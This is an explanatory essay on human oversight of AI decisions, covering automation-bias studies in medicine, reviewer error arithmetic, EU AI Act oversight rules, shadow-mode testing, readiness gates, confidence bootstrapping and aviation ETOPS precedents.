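Researchers have measured automation bias most thoroughly in medicine, by giving clinicians wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received normal recommendations and scored 84.9 percent on average. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3 percent. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

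The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may just be the loss of good advice. An earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which Stein summarises, measured clinicians' unaided accuracy. Accurate AI advice raised it by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding an explanation to the biased advice hardly helped, and accuracy stayed 9.1 points below the unaided level.

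Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students.

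Other studies found much weaker effects. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, but it contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind. Relying too little on AI is also a problem when the AI is right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports both over-reliance and under-reliance. It adds that clinicians' trust sometimes collapsed after they saw an AI make a mistake, even when it was performing as well as expected.

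The share of an AI's errors that human supervisors catch depends on the task, the people and how plausible the errors look, so an owner cannot copy a single catch rate from the literature.

### What does a reviewer add?

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and a reviewer who checks every case catches 70 percent of the errors. That leaves errors in 0.6 percent of cases. But if the reviewer also changes 1 percent of the correct answers into wrong ones, that adds 0.98 percentage points, bringing the total error rate to about 1.6 percent.

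In general, if e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches and s is the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

With the same reviewer, the benefit shrinks as the AI improves:

| AI's error rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.95% | 2.45% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.98% | 1.58% |
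| 1% | 0.3% | 0.99% | 1.29% |
| 0.2% | 0.06% | 1.00% | 1.06% |

This reviewer makes the results worse when the AI's error rate is below about 1.4 percent. The table also uses an optimistic assumption, that the reviewer still catches 70 percent of errors when they are very rare.

Even when the AI's error rate falls to 1 percent, a reviewer who causes many minor mistakes but prevents a few expensive ones can still be worth the wages. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a correct invoice, the supplier might wait another day for the money, whereas a wrong payment costs $10,000.

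Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough data to do this calculation for real people. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI that cites medical sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

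CORA, the AI, did better than the physicians it was helping. The study's counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent. If we treat the physicians as its reviewers, they reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34 percent) and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10 percent). Physicians using CORA were wrong 17.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for CORA alone. In 44 of CORA's 92 errors, the physician's first answer had also been wrong, so the physician had little chance of catching the mistake.

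In practice, a doctor can examine the patient or order another test, which isn't possible with an exam question. But the result fits other trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, although physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A second reviewer helps less than it would if the two caught errors independently. In that case, two people who each caught 70 percent of errors would together miss only 9 percent. But in an experiment that Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation hadn't flagged, perhaps because each person assumed that somebody else had checked.

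### Do people lose the skill?

A good reviewer may get worse by relying on the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. The centres used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

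Patients in the two periods differed somewhat, but the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The doctors also knew when the AI was off, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that some other change at the centres caused the decline. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed about the same.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had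 the AI, but the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill.

The results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were less attentive without the AI because they were still using it on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. If that is right, people are least attentive in the arrangement most owners plan for, where the AI normally works and a person covers its occasional failures. Thirteen doctors are too few to settle the question. A Japanese study that followed doctors for three years, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also found no decline, though the doctors' growing experience could have hidden one.

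### What helps

Stein recommends that for serious decisions, a qualified person should form a view before seeing the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think for themselves, for example by asking for their own decision first or making them wait for the AI's. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they got the advice with an explanation.

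Answering first gives only limited protection, because people can still change their minds. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. Recording the first answer and sending disagreements to a second person is therefore safer than letting the reviewer quietly switch.

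**Planted errors.** Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. The inserted pictures make threats less rare and make it possible to measure how many the screeners catch. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reports that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards.

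The invoice company could do the same by planting 50 wrong invoices over a month and using software to block payment of any the clerk approves. If the clerk catches 35, the estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 56 to 81 percent. Without such a test, errors the clerk misses can make the AI's record look better than it is. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, just as the staged approaches that test the vehicle's brake have to resemble real approaches.

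**Shorter shifts.** European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review before a break. Uber's operators could drive for 4.5 hours before a compulsory break, although the company recommended one after 2.5 hours. An owner who adopts short shifts needs to employ enough reviewers to cover the breaks.

Having more time does not fully protect supervisors from wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

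**Authority to refuse.** If a clerk has to justify every rejection but no approvals, approving is easier. Stein cites experiments in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable for the result. Merely complying with a procedure didn't have this effect. He recommends that a named person answer for each decision and that managers protect people who disagree with the AI. There is less direct evidence about authority than about accountability, but it would be unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had no real power to change.

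**Practice without the AI.** Pilots who experience deliberate automation failures in training become less prone to automation bias than those who are only told that failures can happen, but some bias remains. Stein recommends that reviewers regularly do selected work without AI. The colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice is enough, so the owner should compare results with and without AI over time.

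**Warnings about particular cases.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them deliberately wrong. Some physicians saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the two cues came together, the trial can't show which one helped. A traffic light could also do harm by showing green for a wrong answer if the other models make the same mistake as the AI.

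### Should the law require human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
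- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

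Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The rules then create a false sense of security, make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, and shift the blame for its mistakes onto front-line staff. Green would instead require a public body to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the system went into use.

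Training and rules do not ensure that human supervisors catch an AI's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias but sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Physicians in Pakistan had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, yet they still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had an operator in the seat, a training programme and a ban on phones, but the official investigation found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause.

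The case for keeping the rules is that without them, a provider could sell a system that nobody can understand or stop. People catch some errors and can also deal with problems that have little to do with accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be included to explain a decision, treat the people it affects with dignity or take responsibility for it. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI needs somebody with the power to reopen the case, even if that person would have missed the error in a routine check.

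Green's argument is stronger against treating human oversight as proof of safety than against requiring it. A company can meet his demand for evidence by planting errors for its reviewers to find and publishing the share they catch. If an AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, and reviewers catch only 20 percent of its errors and wrongly change 1 percent of its correct outputs, the final error rate is about 2.6 percent. The company would comply with a rule requiring human review while making more mistakes than the AI alone.

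## How can one tell that a system is ready for more autonomy?

Planting errors tests the reviewers, but a company also has to test its AI before letting it pay some invoices without review. The safest way to start is to run the AI on real cases without acting on its answers.

### Shadow mode

A company can test an invoice AI in what engineers call shadow mode. The AI receives each invoice at the same time as the clerk and records what it would do, but only the clerk's decision takes effect. After 3,000 invoices the company has 3,000 pairs of decisions to compare, and no supplier has received a wrong payment because of the AI. Somebody has to investigate the disagreements, since the clerk may be wrong. They should also check a random sample of the agreements, since both may have made the same mistake.

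The main limit of shadow mode is that the AI's choices never change what happens next. This hardly matters for invoices, because paying one rarely affects another, but it matters a great deal for a vehicle. Suppose a human drives a forklift while the AI, in shadow mode, proposes a course each second that would take it 2 centimetres too far to the left. Each proposal looks acceptable because it starts from a position the driver has just corrected. If the AI were driving, these errors would add up to 20 centimetres after ten seconds, and the forklift might scrape the racks. A skilled driver also avoids awkward situations, so the record will contain few of the ones the AI would get into.

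Shadow mode can therefore show that an AI isn't ready, but a good result only justifies letting the AI act under supervision.

### What supervision hides

Under supervision the AI's choices do have consequences, but so do the supervisor's. When a supervisor steps in, nobody sees what the AI would have done next. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, tried to fill this gap for Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and another 65,000 miles with nobody there between January 2019 and September 2020. They had 18 contacts with other road users or objects, most of them minor. To estimate how many more the operators had prevented, Waymo reconstructed what would have happened after each takeover:

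1. It gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor data from the moment of the takeover, and simulated what the car would have done. It used the software version that had been driving at the time, because later versions had benefited from these same events.
2. It checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If so, it simulated the other road user too. If the simulated car brakes, the driver behind would probably have braked as well, even though the recording shows them driving on.
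4. If the two still touched, it estimated the severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

The simulations added 29 contacts, so the real ones made up only 38 percent of the estimated total. The eight most severe contacts were bad enough to set off an airbag, and five of them happened only in simulation. Ignoring the takeovers would therefore have made the software look much too safe. But more than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact, so counting each one as a prevented crash would have greatly overstated the danger.

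These reconstructions depend on how they model human behaviour. Waymo's model gave each road user a single fixed response, whereas real drivers vary in how quickly they react. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". No simulation is needed for invoices, because a payment that the clerk blocked would otherwise have gone out.

Errors that the supervisor misses distort the record in the other direction, because they look like successes. Suppose a clerk reviews 250 of the AI's decisions and corrects none. If the clerk never misses an error, the zero-failure bound gives a 95 percent upper limit of 1.2 percent on the AI's error rate. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 2.4 percent, because an AI with that error rate would be corrected as often as one with a 1.2 percent error rate under a perfect reviewer. In general, with n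 decisions, no corrections and a catch rate c, the limit is about 3/(n × c).

The catch rate is uncertain. Based on the earlier test with 50 planted errors, it could plausibly be as low as 56 percent, which would give a limit of 2.1 percent.

The trend in corrections can mislead too. If corrections fall from 20 a month to 10, the AI may be making half as many errors, or the clerk may have gone from catching 80 percent of them to catching 40 percent. The second is quite likely because people become less attentive when errors are rare. Planting errors every month is the simplest way to tell the two apart.

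The AI's record also leaves out the cases it escalates. If it acts alone on easy invoices and escalates hard ones, its results on the easy ones are weak evidence of how it would handle the hard ones. The company can have the AI record its own answer to each escalated case and hide that answer from the clerk until the clerk has decided. This runs the AI in shadow mode on the cases it would handle alone if given more autonomy.

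### What the log should contain

An accurate log can still leave out something important, such as whether a driverless car's monitor failed by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. In August 2026 Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who know only the number of failures. All the assessors used conservative Bayesian inference.

Both kinds of assessor need the same amount of evidence until the first failure, after which they can reach very different conclusions. In the running example, the assessor believed that every such system fails at least once in a million decisions, and needed about 7,660 decisions in total to reach 95 percent confidence after one failure.

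Now suppose the system is a monitor, and the log also shows that the failure was a missed danger. By Salako and Muhammad's result, the same assessor's worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there, however many successes follow. This happens because the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that good monitors err only by intervening needlessly, in which case a monitor that missed a danger cannot be good. The assessor therefore needs grounds for believing that even good monitors sometimes make both kinds of error. If the probability of each kind is taken to be at least one in two million, confidence returns to 95 percent after about 9,270 decisions.

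That is only a fifth more than 7,660, but the gap grows as the target gets stricter. In Salako and Muhammad's own example, with a target of about one failure in ten billion, an assessor with the detailed log can need about a thousand times as many further successes after a failure.

The assessor with the coarse log reaches an optimistic conclusion because conservative Bayesian inference doesn't account for unrecorded details. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of error types and reporting the lowest confidence. After two failures, the possible combinations are two missed dangers, two needless interventions, or one of each. Their examples use invented data and assume that every decision has been labelled correctly. They acknowledge that they haven't modelled the problem of incorrect labels.

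A useful log would contain:

- every decision, including the successful ones, so that there is a total to divide by
- the software version and its settings
- the inputs, in enough detail to replay the case
- the conditions, such as the site, the weather and the speed
- what the AI chose, or would have chosen if it escalated
- every intervention, who made it and why
- the right answer, and whether somebody observed it or reconstructed it
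- the type, severity and cause of each error, including near misses.

Near misses are worth investigating because they are usually more common than accidents. Koopman and Wagner argue that if near misses are much more common, finding and fixing their causes can build confidence faster than accidents accumulate.

### Designing a gate

A gate is a condition, fixed in advance, that a system must meet before it gets more autonomy. Suppose the invoice AI may act alone once experts have checked 300 of its decisions and found no serious error. A system with a true serious-error rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^300. A system with a rate of 1 percent passes only 5 percent of the time, but one with a rate of 0.5 percent passes 22 percent of the time, and a good system with a rate of 0.1 percent fails 26 percent of the time by chance.

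The company can reduce the bad luck by checking more decisions and tolerating a few errors:

| Gate | Chance of passing at a 1% error rate | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 decisions, no serious error | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 decisions, at most one | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 decisions, at most two | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three gates are equally likely to stop a system with a 1 percent error rate. The larger gates are more likely to pass good systems, but they also pass more systems with a 0.5 percent error rate. If that rate is unacceptable, the company has to design the gate to stop systems at 0.5 percent, which roughly doubles the number of decisions to check.

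**Severity classes.** A gate that counts all errors together can hide a disaster among trifles. An AI that used to make 40 small bookkeeping errors a month and now makes ten, plus one irrecoverable payment to a fraudster, has improved by that count. It is better to set a separate limit for each class of error. For 3,000 checked invoices, the limits might be:

| Class of error | Number allowed | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
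|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account that the bank can't recall | 0 | Above 0.1% |
| Wrong amount that the company can recover | 8 | Above about 0.5% |
| Wrong bookkeeping code | 45 | Above about 2% |

Waymo divides its tests in a similar way. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases new driving software. One compares predicted collision rates, separated by severity, with rates for human drivers. Another replays conflicts that other road users started, and scores the software against a model of an attentive human driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so a good result with other cars can't make up for a poor one with cyclists. A further criterion covers cars that stop or get stranded, with target rates that depend on the planned size of the deployment.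 A rate that is harmless in a small fleet can leave enough stranded cars in a large one to block a city's junctions.

Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets. They want industry and regulators to agree first on how to measure risk, and Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. Setting measures before targets is reasonable for a standard, but until there is one, outsiders can't judge whether the gates are strict. Waymo also can't add all the risks into a single number, so people make the final decision by weighing different kinds of evidence.

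**Sequential testing.** A company doesn't have to wait for all 628 decisions if the answer is clear sooner. A sequential test lets it stop early without making it easier for a bad system to pass, because the company sets the rules for stopping beforehand. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well a good and a bad error rate explain the results so far. For rates of 0.1 and 1 percent, with about a 5 percent chance of being wrong in either direction, its rules are simple:

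- With no serious error, the AI passes after 326 decisions.
- Each serious error adds another 255 decisions to the total it needs.
- The AI fails if it makes two serious errors in the first 185 decisions or three in the first 440, and so on.

A good system needs about 420 decisions on average instead of 628, and a hopeless one fails quickly.

Before anyone sees the test results, the company should write down the limits for passing, the number of cases, the definition of a serious error and the names of the judges. Otherwise, somebody under pressure to launch can reclassify a serious error as minor or exclude a bad week as unrepresentative. The company should also decide in advance what happens after a failed attempt, because a developer who makes trivial changes and tries again can pass by luck. Suppose the test requires 300 decisions without a serious error. If ten versions each make serious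 errors in 1 percent of decisions, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one passes. Each new attempt therefore needs fresh cases and a stricter limit, or evidence that the developer has fixed the cause of the failure.

### Permitting only as much exposure as the evidence supports

For very rare and serious harms, no practical readiness test can justify unlimited use of a system, but a test may justify limited use, which then produces evidence for expanding use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this confidence bootstrapping and work out how quickly use can safely expand.

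In the simplest version, an assessor states a prior confidence P that the system has no fault that could ever cause an accident. This would be a bold claim about an AI, but it can be reasonable for a simple protective layer such as the warehouse vehicle's scanner and brake. After a period without an accident, the assessor wants to know the chance of getting through a further period k times as long. If a faulty system had a chance x of surviving the first period, the answer is

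[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, that is about 0.7. It describes a faulty vehicle that was fairly likely to get through its first 400 hours but has only about a one-in-six chance of getting through the next 2,000. Even in this worst case, the chance of no accident in those 2,000 hours is 95 percent. Bishop and colleagues call the 2,000 hours the confidence horizon. It depends heavily on P:

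| Prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault | Confidence horizon after 400 hours without an accident, at 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 16 hours |
| 0.50 | 80 hours |
| 0.82 | 400 hours |
| 0.90 | 1,200 hours |
| 0.92 | 2,000 hours |
| 0.93 | 4,000 hours |

These hours are a total for the whole fleet, so one vehicle working 40 hours a week would take almost a year to use up 2,000 hours, but ten would take five weeks. The company can therefore control the risk by choosing how fast it adds vehicles. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which at k = 5 would cover the same five vehicles for another ten years. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, this horizon shrinks to about 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. As long as there are no accidents, the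 horizon recovers and then grows.

Bishop and colleagues don't think anyone can have much confidence that driverless cars have no dangerous faults. They suggest using the method only for a short initial period and basing it on a belief that accidents are very rare. If prior confidence in that belief is 80 percent and the required confidence of no accident is 90 percent, k is 3. A test that starts with one car for a month could then run three cars in the second month and nine in the third. The 13 car-months completed after three months would support another 39, or just over four months with the same nine cars.

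A single accident invalidates this kind of argument, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when even one serious accident would be a strong warning sign. But even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents, and other statistical methods are then needed. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change.

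A company can extend the conditions of use as well as the amount. Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018), in *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a rule for choosing the roads and times of day for the next test drive. A drive is permitted if

α × estimated risk + (1 − α) × uncertainty

stays below a fixed tolerance, where α rises towards 1 as the estimates improve. With a tolerance of 2 percent and α at 0.5, a route with an estimated risk of 1 percent is off limits while the uncertainty is 4 percent, because the sum is 2.5 percent. Once the uncertainty has fallen to 1 percent, the route opens.

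They tested the rule in a simulation based on a month of recorded driving. It reached the target accuracy within 100 drives, compared with 564 when they chose routes and times at random. Without a required minimum, it would have stopped after 61 drives. They warn that results from selected routes can make testers overconfident about the other routes.

Koopman argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that bootstrapping from clean test miles exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased deployment has the same problem. He would make each extension depend on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Bootstrapping also needs something like a safety case to supply P. In the table, 400 clean hours support only 80 more when P is 0.5, so most of the confidence in a long horizon comes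 from P. Koopman's warning applies most strongly to a company that treats its clean miles as the main evidence.

### How aircraft do it

Bootstrapping may explain why aviation regulators can approve new flight software. They require that no catastrophic failure occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which may mean 100 million flights or more. Flight tests before approval might provide 1,000. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that regulators initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they provide the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

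Bishop and colleagues' formula gives plausible numbers. With a prior confidence of 93 percent, 1,000 flights without a failure support another 10,000, about as many as 18 aircraft make in six months at three flights a day. The prior confidence has to come from the development process, and the aviation standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory to test with regulators and did not claim that regulators consciously reason this way.

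Regulators extended permission step by step for twin-engine airliners. If one engine stops, the aircraft has to reach an airport using the other engine, so American rules once kept twins within 60 minutes of an airport. According to EncycloReader, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, and TWA flew the first such service that February, from Boston to Paris. FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-42B, Extended Operations (ETOPS) and Polar Operations* (2007) lists later steps, including a 138-minute policy in 1994 and a 207-minute policy in 2000.

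The gates are public. Under FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* rules, the usual route to approval requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service by that combination of aircraft and engine worldwide. The rate of engine shutdowns in flight, averaged over the past 12 months, also has to be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants:

| Maximum diversion time | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Eight-hour flights per shutdown | Chance that the other engine also stops during the longest diversion |
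|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1,250 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 3,125 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 207 minutes | 0.01 | 6,250 | 1 in 29,000 |

The last two columns are calculated from the shutdown rates, assuming the two engines fail independently. The required reliability rises faster than the diversion time, so a longer route doesn't increase the chance of losing both engines. But bad fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines can stop them both, so the rates alone are not enough. The manufacturer must report the circumstances, weather and cause of every shutdown, and generally must show that it has corrected the cause unless the fleet's rate is already very low.

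The regulator counts engine shutdowns instead of crashes, and shutdowns are common enough to measure. A fleet at the 120-minute limit would have about 12 in 250,000 engine-hours. The evidence is weaker for the strictest test, which allows only two shutdowns in that many hours. A fleet whose true rate was twice the limit would still have about a 12 percent chance of passing. Approval isn't permanent. The worldwide fleet must keep its shutdown rate within set limits afterwards, under a regulation reproduced in training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair companies.

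The warehouse owner could copy much of this by treating forced stops by the scanner like engine shutdowns. The owner could keep the vehicle out of busier aisles until it has run for a set number of hours with few enough forced stops, and the cause of each has been corrected. But an AI's errors, unlike an engine shutdown, can go unnoticed, so the owner also has to test whether the scanner and the log catch them.

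A manufacturer can also get approval without the 250,000 hours. It has to show how it has corrected relevant problems on its earlier aircraft, run the engine through a long test, take it apart for inspection, and fly maximum-length diversions on one engine. An intermediate route combines most of these requirements with 15,000 engine-hours. So regulators accept engineering evidence in place of experience. However, engineers know how engines wear out and can inspect the parts, while nobody can yet inspect a learned model for faults in the same way.

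### How safe is safe enough?

A gate also needs a standard to compare the system with. For driverless cars, this is usually human driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the UN and EU rules it examined both use human performance as the baseline. People disagree about how much better than human drivers the cars should be, and about whether a lower accident rate is enough.

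Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 for releasing driverless cars early, because human drivers keep causing fatal crashes while everyone waits for a nearly perfect car. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Kalra calling the wait a clear case of the perfect being the enemy of the good. Kalra and Groves estimated road deaths under hundreds of possible futures, comparing the release of driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

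Koopman and Wagner point out that the analysis treats the cars' safety at release as known. But nobody can tell a car that is 10 percent safer from one that is 10 percent more dangerous until the cars have driven a very long way. A car that was 10 percent safer would pass RAND's earlier test of 275 million miles without a death only about 7 percent of the time. A developer therefore can't directly apply a rule to release cars when they are 10 percent safer, and in practice would release them when it believes they are.

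That is why Koopman and Wagner's "positive trust balance" approach also requires rigorous engineering, feedback from use and a strong safety culture. The developer would track warning signs tied to the claims in its safety case, and act on near misses instead of waiting for several fatal crashes. Its weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold. Engineering rigour and safety culture are hard to measure, and a company can sincerely overrate its own.

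Other critics question the comparison with deaths that would have happened anyway. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* argues that any harm now is certain, while the future benefit is only hoped for. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents an analogy with drug trials, where a company testing a cancer drug can't skip the rules just because patients would die of cancer in the meantime. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The analogy supports careful trials more than delay, since regulators let companies test drugs on patients in stages.

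A better average can also hide an increase in harm to one group. Suppose 100 road deaths include 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians, and with driverless cars these numbers become 50 and 40. Total deaths fall by 10 percent, but twice as many pedestrians die. Koopman (2024) argues that a driverless car must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups, and that good statistics don't excuse negligent driving, just as a good safety record doesn't allow a human driver to run red lights. Using severity classes and scoring results separately for cyclists and pedestrians is a practical way to address this objection.

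The evidence has also changed since 2017. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* argues that if Waymo's results hold as it expands, the benefit to public health could rival that of seat belts. It cautions that other companies haven't published comparable data. Waymo's results strengthen Kalra and Groves' case for cars with a long record, but they don't help a new developer, whose cars may have little in common with Waymo's.

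Kalra and Groves make a good case against demanding near perfection, and Koopman and Wagner explain what a developer needs when it can't prove even a modest improvement. An owner can follow both by accepting a modest expected improvement for a small first release and increasing exposure only as evidence accumulates. The dispute matters most when the harm is too rare to measure beforehand. The invoice company, by contrast, can measure how often its clerks and the AI each pay the wrong amount and compare the two within a few weeks.

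## When does past experience stop counting?

Suppose the comparison favours the AI, and the company lets it pay routine invoices alone. A few months later the developer releases a new version, and the company buys a business in Portugal whose invoices the AI has never seen. Everything the company knows about the AI comes from the old version working on the old invoices. How much of that knowledge survives depends on what has changed:

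| What changed | Example | What the old record still shows | What needs fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | The developer retrains the AI | How common and how difficult the cases are | How often the new version is wrong |
| The surroundings | Portuguese invoices arrive | How the AI handles the kinds of invoice that both businesses receive | The new kinds of invoice and the new mix |
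| The use | An AI that suggested bookkeeping codes now releases payments | How often its output is wrong | What each error costs and who would notice it |

A change of use is easy to miss because the software and its inputs can stay the same. For example, if a company starts using a system's accounting codes to make payments, an error that an accountant used to correct at the end of the month may go unnoticed until the money has gone.

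When the surroundings change, separate error rates for each kind of case are much more useful than a single average. Suppose the AI gets 0.5 percent of typed invoices and 4 percent of scanned ones wrong. If a tenth of the invoices are scans, its overall error rate is 0.85 percent. If half of the Portuguese invoices are scans, the company should expect an error rate of 2.25 percent there, even though the AI is no worse at either kind. The forecast will be too low if Portuguese scans are harder to read than the old ones, so the company still has to check some of them.

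### Why an update can break what used to work

When engineers change one feature of conventional software, they can test that feature and run a limited set of checks on the rest. Adelard explains that they must rerun every test on a learned component, even if they meant the change to fix only one weakness.

A model that sorts inputs into categories in effect draws boundaries between those categories, and retraining moves the boundaries. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes how a slight shift can turn even a confident, correct answer into a wrong one. This is most likely when developers add new categories. Retraining the invoice AI to recognise credit notes could therefore make it misread some ordinary invoices it used to read correctly.

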